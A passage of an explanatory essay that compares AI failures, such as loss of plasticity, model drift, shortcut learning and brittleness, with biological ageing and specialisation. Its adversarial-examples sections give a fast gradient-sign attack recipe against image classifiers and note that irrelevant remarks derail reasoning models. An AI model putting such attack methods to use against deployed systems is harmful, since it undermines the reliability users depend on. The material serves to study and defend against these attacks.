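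Some units died, meaning that they came to output zero for every example. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. If training makes the sum negative for every example, a small change to the incoming weights has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

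The weights also grew larger. Large weights are often associated with a loss that is very steep in some directions and shallow in others. A learning rate small enough to be safe in the steep directions makes progress slow in the shallow ones.

Finally, the units became more alike. The researchers measured this by the effective rank of each layer,

erank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the layer's activity that the k-th independent pattern accounts for (technically, the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all). Ten equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 10. Two patterns with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give only about 1.4, because the second adds so little. A layer with a low effective rank may be adequate for the task it has just learned, but it offers few different signals for learning the next one.

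These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse even though the three measures looked much the same as in ordinary training. Normalisation and Adam, two other popular techniques, also made it worse. Networks with normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, did better than ordinary ones at first and worse later. With Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, the share of dead units rose early to about 60%.

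This is quite close to Williams's theory. Researchers adopted these techniques because they gave good results in a single training run, and hardly anyone had checked their effects over thousands of tasks. A technique that helps early but does harm later could therefore become standard. The obvious response is to select for late performance, as Rose did with his flies. Dohare and colleagues did something similar when they tuned possible remedies for the ImageNet tasks, choosing the settings with the best average accuracy over 5,000 tasks.

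### Resetting a few units at a time

One simple remedy is to penalise large weights, which kept a network improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. Another is to shrink all the weights slightly at each step and add a little random noise. The most successful was a new method, continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units while the rest of the network keeps training as before.

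It needs a measure of how useful each unit is. For unit i in a layer, the utility uᵢ is a running average that the computer updates at every step:

uᵢ ← 0.99 uᵢ + 0.01 |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's output and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. A unit has low utility if its output is usually near zero or if the next layer gives it little weight. The developer also chooses a replacement rate ρ and a maturity threshold m. The algorithm then runs as follows:

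1. Give the network small random weights, and set the utility and age of every hidden unit to zero.
2. Take the next training example and update all the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
3. In each hidden layer, add one to every unit's age and update its utility.
4. Count the units older than m, multiply by ρ, and add the result to a running total for that layer.
5. If the total exceeds one, pick the mature unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, and set its utility and age back to zero. Subtract one from the total.
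6. Go back to step 2.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output until gradient descent changes them. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the maturity threshold it would be the next unit replaced. Replacement is slow. In the experiment with 100 classes, the last hidden layer had 512 units and ρ was 0.00001, so the number of units due for replacement grew by about 0.005 per step and the algorithm replaced one unit roughly every 200 steps.

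In that experiment, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity, and it beat the other methods on the ImageNet tasks. For the walking robot, the researchers added a slight penalty on large weights, because without it the method's performance depended too much on the exact settings.

Dohare and colleagues compare the method to variation and selection, which is a better match than tissue renewal, although gradient descent still does most of the learning. The method is somewhat like the gut lining replacing its cells every few days, but a new gut cell is useful because it does the same job as the old one, whereas a new unit is useful because its random weights make it different.

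All of this work used fairly small networks, because a systematic study requires thousands of times more computing than a single training run. The researchers also found that a network may lose no plasticity over a small number of tasks. A language model that goes through a few stages of training and then has its weights frozen may therefore never have this problem.

### Does the change have to be sudden?

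Most of these tasks began abruptly and were mostly unrelated to earlier ones. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou investigated how much of the damage comes from the abruptness. In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, and the labels were randomised again for each new task. When the changes were abrupt, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

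Liu and Mou then made the transitions gradual. They faded each old label into an even mixture of all the possible labels, and then faded the mixture into the new label. When they did this in steps of 2%, the network stayed close to perfect throughout. Making the change in two large steps helped less. They got similar results with a small language model that learned a series of ciphers, when they gradually replaced the old examples with new ones.

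Their explanation is that a sudden change in the task leaves the old weights in a bad starting place, from which gradient descent reaches only a poor solution. After a small change, the weights are still near a good solution and gradient descent can follow it as it moves. They prove this for a special case in which the loss changes from f(w) to

g(w) = f(Mw)

where M is a matrix that changes w only slightly. If f has a minimum at w\*, then g has one at M⁻¹w\*, which is close by. Much of the conclusion is already in this assumption, since it guarantees that there is always an equally good solution near the old one. When a real task changes, nothing guarantees that.

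Gradual change doesn't always prevent loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou saw a minor loss after task 35 in the experiment with random labels. Dohare and colleagues had also tested a slowly changing problem, in which one input bit flipped at a time, and the error rose over time with all six types of unit they tried. That network had only five hidden units and was trained to imitate one with a hundred, so it may be a special case.

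Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that keep adapting during use without being given the correct answers. Their tests included a benchmark in which one kind of image corruption, such as blur or snow, gradually gives way to another. The classifiers became less accurate over long runs, and resetting them periodically helped. These classifiers learn from their own predictions, so their mistakes accumulate. Because Wang and colleagues use accuracy to measure plasticity, it is hard to tell whether the classifiers became less able to learn or had learned the wrong things.

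The severity of the problem therefore depends heavily on how tasks change, and benchmarks that switch suddenly between unrelated tasks probably exaggerate it for systems whose surroundings change slowly. Unlike an animal, which ages even if nothing around it changes, a network that isn't training loses no plasticity, however much time passes.

### Early damage

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for their first few months. After they reopened it, few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens were almost blind in it. Closing an adult cat's eye for longer had no such effect. The months when this damage can happen are called a critical period, and surgeons try to remove dense cataracts from babies' eyes early because of it.

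Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto tried something similar with neural networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a network to classify blurred images, then switched to sharp ones and kept training for a long time. The network recovered if they switched early enough, but after a later switch its accuracy stayed lower despite the further training on sharp images. They also tried short periods of blur at different stages of training, and these did the most harm when they came early.

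The type of defect also mattered. Starting training with upside-down images did no lasting damage, because they still contain edges and fine detail, and the network had to relearn only how to combine them. Images of pure random noise did less harm than blurred ones. The researchers suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred images that pictures have no fine detail. Similarly, rearing kittens in complete darkness delays the end of their critical period.

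This analogy is better than most because it led to an experiment whose result wasn't obvious in advance. The mechanisms are only partly alike. In animals, critical periods end partly because of specific changes in the brain, including the growth of protein nets around certain neurons. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in adult rats in 2002, closing one eye altered the visual cortex again, as it does in young animals. Artificial networks have no such nets. Achille and colleagues tracked the Fisher information, the measure of a weight's importance that EWC also uses, and found that it rose quickly early in training and then fell. They concluded that the network forms its strong connections early and hardly changes them later. Michael Kleinman, with Achille and Soatto, later found critical periods even in very simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. Learning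 can evidently produce such periods by itself, but we can't infer from this how much of the effect in kittens has the same cause.

Less extreme early training can also harm later performance. The preprint by Dohare and colleagues describes work by Ash and Adams, who trained a network first on part of a dataset and then on all of it. This network performed worse than one trained on the whole dataset from the start.

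A critical period is part of development rather than old age, and a kitten's ends while the cat is still young. In networks, the critical period comes early in a single training run, while the loss of plasticity on ImageNet built up over many tasks. In both cases, earlier learning leaves the network in a state that makes later learning harder.

Both can also be cured by starting again from new random weights, which no animal can do. According to Dohare and colleagues, this is the usual way to add a lot of new data to a system, and for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars each time. In Kirkwood's theory, the upkeep of a body is worthwhile only up to a point. Developers face a similar choice, and methods that preserve plasticity are worth using mainly where replacing the network would be expensive or slow.

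### A fixed model in a changing world

A model with frozen weights can't lose plasticity, but its predictions can still get worse. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues call this "AI aging" and define a model's age as the time since its last training. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets. The models were a form of linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and gradient boosting), and a small neural network. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at American airports, 11 covered share prices, four covered waiting times at hospital clinics, and two covered the weather in Basel.

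None of these models was in actual use. The researchers simulated deployment by picking a date at random, training a model on the year before it, and testing the model on data from some later time. They repeated this thousands of times with different dates and delays. For a model of age T trained up to time t₀, they calculated the relative error

E(T) = MSE(t₀ + T) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. A value of 2 means that this error has doubled since training.

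Vela and colleagues saw degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset. They set no minimum for how much worse a model had to get, so the figure doesn't mean that the models that declined became useless. It also doesn't mean that 91% of AI systems in use decline. Some models got worse slowly, while others were accurate for a year or so and then failed quickly. In some cases the typical error barely grew while the worst errors became much larger.

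They chose datasets without sudden jumps, and on the same data one type of model could fail badly while another remained accurate. From this they concluded that drift in the data cannot fully explain the decline, and that the true causes lie in the models. The first conclusion is right, but the second goes too far. The expected error of a fixed model f at time t is

E[(y − f(x))²], with x and y drawn from the data of time t

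In this expression f stays the same, so a lasting rise in the error must come from a change in the inputs x, the outcomes y or the relation between them. How much such a change affects the error depends on the model.

The change may also be hard to see in graphs of the outcomes, which Vela and colleagues inspected for sudden jumps. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and y equals x in the training year and −x the year after. A graph of y looks the same in both years, but a model that learned y = x goes from always right to always wrong.

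Slow growth can also cause errors in some models. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so unlike a linear model, it can never predict a share price above the highest one in that data. When a share price rises steadily, the forest's error will grow rapidly even though the trend was easy to foresee, which may account for some of the abrupt failures.

In 2025 Vallijah Subasri and colleagues studied models that predict deaths among patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. They identified harmful shifts in the mix of patients, in where patients came from and in laboratory tests. Updating a model when a monitoring system detected such a shift improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models also made worse predictions on text written longer after their training, and that making the models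 larger did not solve this. A chatbot that can search the web avoids some of the resulting errors without any change to its weights.

The closest biological counterpart is a healthy animal whose habitat has changed. The snowshoe hare turns white as the days shorten in autumn. Where snow now comes later, a white hare stands out against brown ground, however young it is. Calling this ageing would wrongly suggest that the hare needs repair. Similarly, an outdated frozen model needs recent data, and resetting some of its units would not make it more up to date.

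Retraining on recent data also brings problems. Vela and colleagues point out that developers must know when to retrain and must have correct answers for recent cases, and that an updated model may suffer catastrophic forgetting. A longer training period isn't always better, because it covers more seasons and rare events but also includes more outdated data.

The program that runs a model can deteriorate, though. *Bio-inspired Mechanism and Model Exploration of Software Aging* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2014) traces the term "software aging" to 1995, when Huang used it for programs that slow down or crash after running for a long time. One common cause is a memory leak, in which a program keeps reserving memory without releasing it. Chen and colleagues compare leaked and leftover data to free radicals, the reactive molecules that some biologists blame for ageing. In both cases, they argue,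 a harmful by-product of normal activity builds up faster than the system can remove it. They found that cleaning up this data reduced the problem, which is what one would expect from the comparison, but an engineer who knew about memory leaks would have expected it too. Restarting the program also works, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

People who use a model over the internet may also notice a decline when the company replaces the model. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking. The model's behaviour had changed a great deal, but the test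 gave no evidence that it had become less able.

### Old chatbots and a dementia test

The most literal comparison appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, where the medical journal prints humorous research. In *Age against the machine* (2024), Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. It covers skills including memory, attention, language and drawing, and a score of 26 or more out of 30 is generally considered normal.

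| Chatbot | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 26 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 16 |

The chatbots were good at naming animals and repeating sentences, but they had trouble with visual tasks, and none could draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Dayan and colleagues concluded that almost all showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that older chatbots (those released earlier) tended to do worse, as older patients do. They suggested that the six-point gap between the two Geminis, released less than a year apart, might indicate "rapidly progressing dementia".

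The paper also states plainly that such terms are only metaphors, not meant to imply any similarity between people and chatbots in ageing or cognitive decline. Some readers missed this. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024), for example, reported that AI programs begin to show mild impairment as they grow older.

Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows* reports two objections from other researchers. Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital, argued that a test designed for people measures skills that have little to do with the text-based work chatbots might do in a clinic. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou noted that the study tested each model only once, so it could not show change over time. Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. He wrote that the team wanted to show how human thinking differs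 from what language models do, and to question research that presents chatbots as full substitutes for doctors.

Sterling and Daneshjou's objection refutes the claim about age. When researchers compare people of 70 with people of 30 on a single day, part of the difference may come from schooling or childhood health rather than age, so they also follow the same people for decades. With chatbots, the whole effect is a difference between generations. Gemini 1.5 did better than Gemini 1.0 because Google had built a better model, not because Gemini 1.0 had declined.

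Even as a comparison between products, the evidence for a trend is weak, since it consists of only two pairs of versions. The ChatGPT versions differ by one point, for copying a drawing of a cube, and ChatGPT 4o earned it only after the researchers told it to draw with typed characters. The Gemini versions differ by six points, two of which the newer version gained on questions about time and place by giving a location for itself.

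The low scores on visual tasks were a real limitation of the chatbots of 2024, and doctors had reason to know about it. *DiAbot*, a later paper about a chatbot that screens people for dementia, cites the study for these scores. Testing whether a model declines with age would require a different experiment, in which researchers keep a copy of the weights and repeat the same test years later. With the same software and settings, the scores would be the same apart from any randomness in how the model generates text.

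## Brittleness: systems tuned to expected conditions

Like the snowshoe hare with its white winter coat, the giant panda is closely fitted to one set of conditions. It lives almost entirely on bamboo, for which few other large animals compete, but all the plants of one bamboo species in a region may flower and die together. When this happened in China's Min Mountains in the mid-1970s, well over a hundred pandas starved. Ecologists call the panda a specialist. A generalist such as the brown bear, which eats berries, fish, roots and carrion, would probably have found other food.

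Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the conditions they expected but fails badly when those conditions change a little. The comparison with specialists suggests that the more closely training fits a model to its usual conditions, the worse it will do in others.

A species can become a specialist through a trade-off, where a trait that helps in the usual environment does harm elsewhere, or through neglect, where an unused ability decays because selection no longer maintains it. Biologists have tried to tell these apart in *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown on glucose since 1988. In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that after 20,000 generations the bacteria had become worse at using many other foods, and they attributed most of the loss to trade-offs. When Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx measured growth more directly in 2014, they found fewer losses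 and some improvements. The losses were mainly in populations with unusually high mutation rates, which points to neglect. The distinction matters for AI because a system that lost an ability through neglect could have kept it with little loss of performance in the conditions it was tuned for.

### Overfitting and shortcuts

Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line but not exactly on it. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it may have to bend sharply to do so and be far off between the points. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly, but it predicts new ones better. Statisticians say the curve has overfitted, and they traditionally expected this from any model with too many adjustable numbers for its data.

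Large neural networks often avoid overfitting. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly labelled images, and the networks memorised the labels. They therefore had enough capacity to memorise the correct labels too, but when trained on those, they classified new images well.

A model can also learn a rule that works on new data of the same kind as its training data, but for the wrong reason. Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this shortcut learning in 2020. For example, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. The networks could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one system than in the others, so knowing the source of an X-ray helped predict the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals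 outside their training data.

Testing on examples held back from training exposes overfitting but not a shortcut, because the held-back X-rays contain the same clue. Animals use shortcuts as well. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea on a dark beach by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, but on a developed beach this may lead them to a hotel.

### Highly optimised tolerance

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) proposes a general theory of why well-designed systems are brittle. It models a forest as a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark falls on one cell. If that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might fall.

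A dense forest of randomly placed trees burns almost completely. A planner who knows where sparks usually fall can do much better by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. The best layouts have many small stands where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. Carlson and Doyle also tried a simpler procedure, somewhat like natural selection, which added one tree at a time wherever it most increased the expected yield. On a 32-by-32 grid, it reached yields above 0.9.

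Such a forest is very sensitive to mistakes. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to fall evenly over the forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because the large stands that the planner left unprotected are the most likely to be hit. In a random forest, where the sparks fall makes no difference. A planner can guard against such surprises by giving up some yield.

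The same thing happens with only two hazards. Suppose that a system has one unit of protection to divide between them, and that a hazard which meets protection x causes a loss of 1/x. The first hazard has probability 0.99 and the second 0.01. The expected loss is

p₁/x₁ + p₂/x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = 1

At the best split, moving a little protection from one hazard to the other changes nothing, so p₁/x₁² = p₂/x₂². Each hazard's protection is therefore proportional to the square root of its probability, which gives x₁ ≈ 0.91 and x₂ ≈ 0.09.

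| | Best split (0.91 and 0.09) | Equal split (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the common hazard strikes | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Loss when the rare hazard strikes | 10.95 | 2.00 |
| Expected loss as forecast | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Expected loss if both become equally likely | about 6.0 | 2.00 |

Compared with an equal split, tuning cuts the expected loss by 40% if the forecast is right, but triples it if the hazards become equally likely. Tuning remains better until the probability of the rare hazard exceeds 9%, nine times the forecast. The result also depends on protection being scarce. With ten units of protection instead of one, every loss in the table falls to a tenth, and even the rare hazard causes a loss of only about 1.1.

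Similarly, evolution tends not to maintain defences that a species doesn't need. Guam's native forest birds evolved without tree-climbing snakes and had little defence against the brown tree snake, which reached the island around the end of the Second World War. Within about four decades, the snake had wiped out most of these bird species. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the more general example of a complex organism that can withstand large changes in its surroundings, yet die when microbes or a toxin damage the mechanism that lets it do so.

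Carlson and Doyle also claimed that the sizes of failures in optimised systems follow power laws, in which enormous failures are much more common than in a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that they got this result by assuming other power laws at the start. The two-hazard example shows that the argument about brittleness does not depend on this claim, and Carlson and Doyle themselves called power laws the least important feature of such systems.

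### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers can also fail on pictures that look ordinary. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network classified correctly. They chose a wrong label for each picture, then used a computer to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its normal range. The search succeeded for every picture they tried, and the change was usually hard to see. AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich".

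These failures rarely happen by accident. The network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them barely readable, but it classified none correctly after deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

The reason for this difference, according to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a unit adds them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 1/255, a single step of brightness, typically alters the sum by about 0.015 if the directions are random, because most of the changes cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, they add up to 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a fast attack:

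x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

This explains how tiny changes can have large effects, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns involved are useful. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f(x) useful if it agrees with the label on average:

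E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this is still true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Many features are useful but not robust. To show that networks rely on them, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then used that label as the correct one. To a person, the whole set seemed mislabelled, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat. Yet a new network trained on this set classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore have contained information about what cats look like in photographs, even though people could not see it.

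They also did the reverse, rebuilding the pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a much more robust classifier, though *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that it was also less accurate on natural images.

Adversarial examples of this kind resemble shortcuts more than overfitting. Like the turtles, the network relies on a cue that is nearly always right, and an attacker can reverse the cue without changing anything a person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples could also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

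### Tests on people and monkeys

People still recognised Sinapayen's dog in her doctored photograph when a classifier no longer did, which suggests that human vision is immune to such attacks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then designed changes that fooled all ten at once. Volunteers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

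Volunteers made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. This might have been because the changes made the pictures messier, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same pictures with only the changes flipped upside down. These caused fewer mistakes. In another test, volunteers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after it had been altered to look like a dog to a network. They chose the answer favoured by the alteration more often than they would have by chance. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

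The changes in that experiment were large enough to notice. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller ones, of 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255, and set no time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The choices leaned towards the version that networks scored as more cat-like, by about 3 to 7 percentage points. People seem to be slightly sensitive to the same patterns, but under normal viewing the rest of the picture overwhelms those patterns.

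Agreement between people and networks also depends on how researchers choose the pictures and the possible answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement dropped nearly to chance in five experiments that controlled for these choices.

The effect was much larger when researchers designed the changes using networks trained on adversarial examples. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories. At the largest size of change tested, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original picture. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect. When the researchers tried to make people report a particular category, they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

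It is debatable whether this counts as fooling anybody. The largest changes averaged about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, and Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, note that two thirds of that amount is enough to paste in a whole object. If someone paints a recognisable bird into a photograph of a dog, a viewer who answers "bird" has not made a mistake. A similar problem affects tests of networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that pictures which fooled the best robust networks often fooled people too, and concluded that making networks more human-like would not solve the problem of adversarial attacks. But if an attack has made the original label wrong, there is no failure for a more human-like network to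 correct.

Guo and colleagues themselves looked for adversarial examples in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain, so they fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design changes to pictures, and showed these to the monkey. They then updated the network with the new recordings, and repeated the process over six days. Their measure of sensitivity for a site with response r was

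s = average over pictures of [largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| found] / σ

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies between pictures.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the corresponding units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks that had trained on adversarial examples. The second difference may be larger than measured, because a better model of the brain might have produced stronger attacks. Some of the changes that affected the sites were so small that people could barely tell the changed pictures from the originals.

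Guo and colleagues asked how monkeys can see so reliably with such sensitive neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox, because the brain need not rely on any single neuron to recognise an object. If thousands of neurons contribute, disturbing one of them may not affect what the animal sees. Szegedy and colleagues' original paper on adversarial examples supports this view, since it found that meaning in an artificial network lies in combinations of units as much as in individual ones.

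*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) has since shown how selective such changes can be. In three monkeys, nearly invisible changes raised the activity of one chosen site while others nearby hardly responded. Such changes could also push groups of sites towards a chosen pattern. Neither study showed that a monkey mistook one object for another, which a comparison with a misclassifying network requires.

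### What resistance costs

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step the computer attacks the network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures:

minimise over w: E[max over δ of L(w; x + δ, y)]

According to the list on LessWrong, this often makes a network less accurate on normal pictures, much as antibiotic resistance can slow a bacterium's growth.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the loss of accuracy grew with the strength of the attack, and argued that it may be unavoidable. A numerical example similar to the paper's shows why. Suppose one feature matches the label y, which is +1 or −1, 95% of the time and is too strong for an attacker to reverse. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average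 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak feature by 0.06 makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A network that must withstand this attack has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

No amount of data would remove the drop in accuracy in this example, but real pictures may be different. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that the drop shrank as the training set grew, and suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. People recognise objects accurately and resist most attacks, which is evidence for this. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) argues that more data can also widen the gap between robust and standard models.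 On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the error of a small network from 1.6% to below 1.2% by mixing adversarial examples into its training.

When resistance slows a bacterium's reproduction, the reason is often that the drug attacks a part the cell needs. Streptomycin binds to the ribosome, which builds proteins. A mutation that stops the drug from binding can also make the ribosome work less well. If a resistant strain leaves 5% fewer descendants per generation than an ordinary one, and the two start equally common, only about one bacterium in 170 is resistant after 100 generations without the drug (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

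This disadvantage can disappear in several ways. Some resistance mutations barely affect growth, and some bacteria switch on their resistance genes only when the drug is present. Others acquire a second mutation that compensates for the first. Stephanie Schrag, Véronique Perrot and Bruce Levin showed in 1997 that once *E. coli* had such a second mutation, restoring the original, drug-sensitive gene made the bacteria grow worse. Stopping the drug would then no longer favour sensitive bacteria.

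Resistant bacteria and robust networks perform worse for different reasons. A resistant bacterium has a damaged part, which another mutation can compensate for. A robust network no longer uses some useful information, and it can recover the lost accuracy only if the pictures contain more robust patterns that it has not yet learned. The comparison also fails once the threat is gone, because a network with fixed weights stays robust whether or not anyone attacks it.

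### Does more optimisation bring more fragility?

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, write that optimising too hard for narrow tasks makes AI systems brittle, as in nature, and recommend exposing them to controlled stress throughout their use. They support this with a theorem that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, a decision-maker can have mistaken beliefs under which the plan that looks best is disastrous. They conclude from this that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems. But the theorem shows only that such beliefs are possible, not that a trained system will have them or that more optimisation makes them more likely.

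Some of the earliest data on adversarial examples seem to support the claim that tuning a system to expected conditions makes it brittle. Szegedy and colleagues tested six digit classifiers. For the least accurate, with an error of 20%, the images had to be changed by an average of 0.14 before it failed on all of them. For the two most accurate, with errors of about 1.6%, a change of only about 0.06 was enough. But another network with an error of 1.9% required 0.086. The least accurate classifier also had a very strong penalty on large weights, which by itself makes a classifier respond less to small changes.

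Larger studies of ordinary changes in the data mostly contradict the prediction. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too, and by a larger margin. Despite years of competition on the old test set, the best models do not seem to have been the most closely tuned to it. Veerabadran and colleagues cite later work in which the gap between people and machines on distorted images narrowed as networks and training sets grew, and machines did better than people on some kinds of noise.

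Carlson and Doyle's theory doesn't predict this because it assumes that protection is scarce. A large network usually has capacity to spare, as the experiment with random labels showed, so learning to handle one kind of picture need not make it worse at another. It is more often short of examples than of capacity. A case that makes up one in 10,000 training examples contributes little to the average loss, though training can still reduce that contribution once the common errors are small. A case that never appears in training doesn't affect the loss at all. Failures on such rare or missing cases are due more to a lack of examples than to a trade-off, and broader training data can correct them.

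Further training on narrow data can still make a capable model more brittle. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of adapting pretrained image models to new tasks. Compared with changing only the last layer, changing all the weights gave accuracy about 2 points higher on data like the new training set, but about 7 points lower on data that differed from it. More optimisation can therefore make a model less brittle when it means learning from more varied data, but more brittle when it means fitting a narrow dataset more closely.

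Protection can also be narrow. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on one type of image noise beat people on that type but did very badly on others, even ones that looked similar to a person. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with a method borrowed from the brain. Neurons in the cortex respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing, so the researchers added noise to the outputs of a network's units, with the same correlations that appear between units when an image changes. This made the networks more robust. Noise based on one natural type of change helped little against others, although noise based on one adversarial attack could protect against other attacks.

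Deliberate attacks remain a weakness even of networks trained to resist them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of four such networks on ImageNet, with and without an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255:

| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
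| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The more accurate networks were also more robust, which again goes against a simple trade-off, although the networks also differed in size and partly in how they were trained. The best still got more than a third of the attacked images wrong. Language models have shown a comparable weakness. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant remark to a maths problem, such as the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance that reasoning models of the time would answer wrongly.

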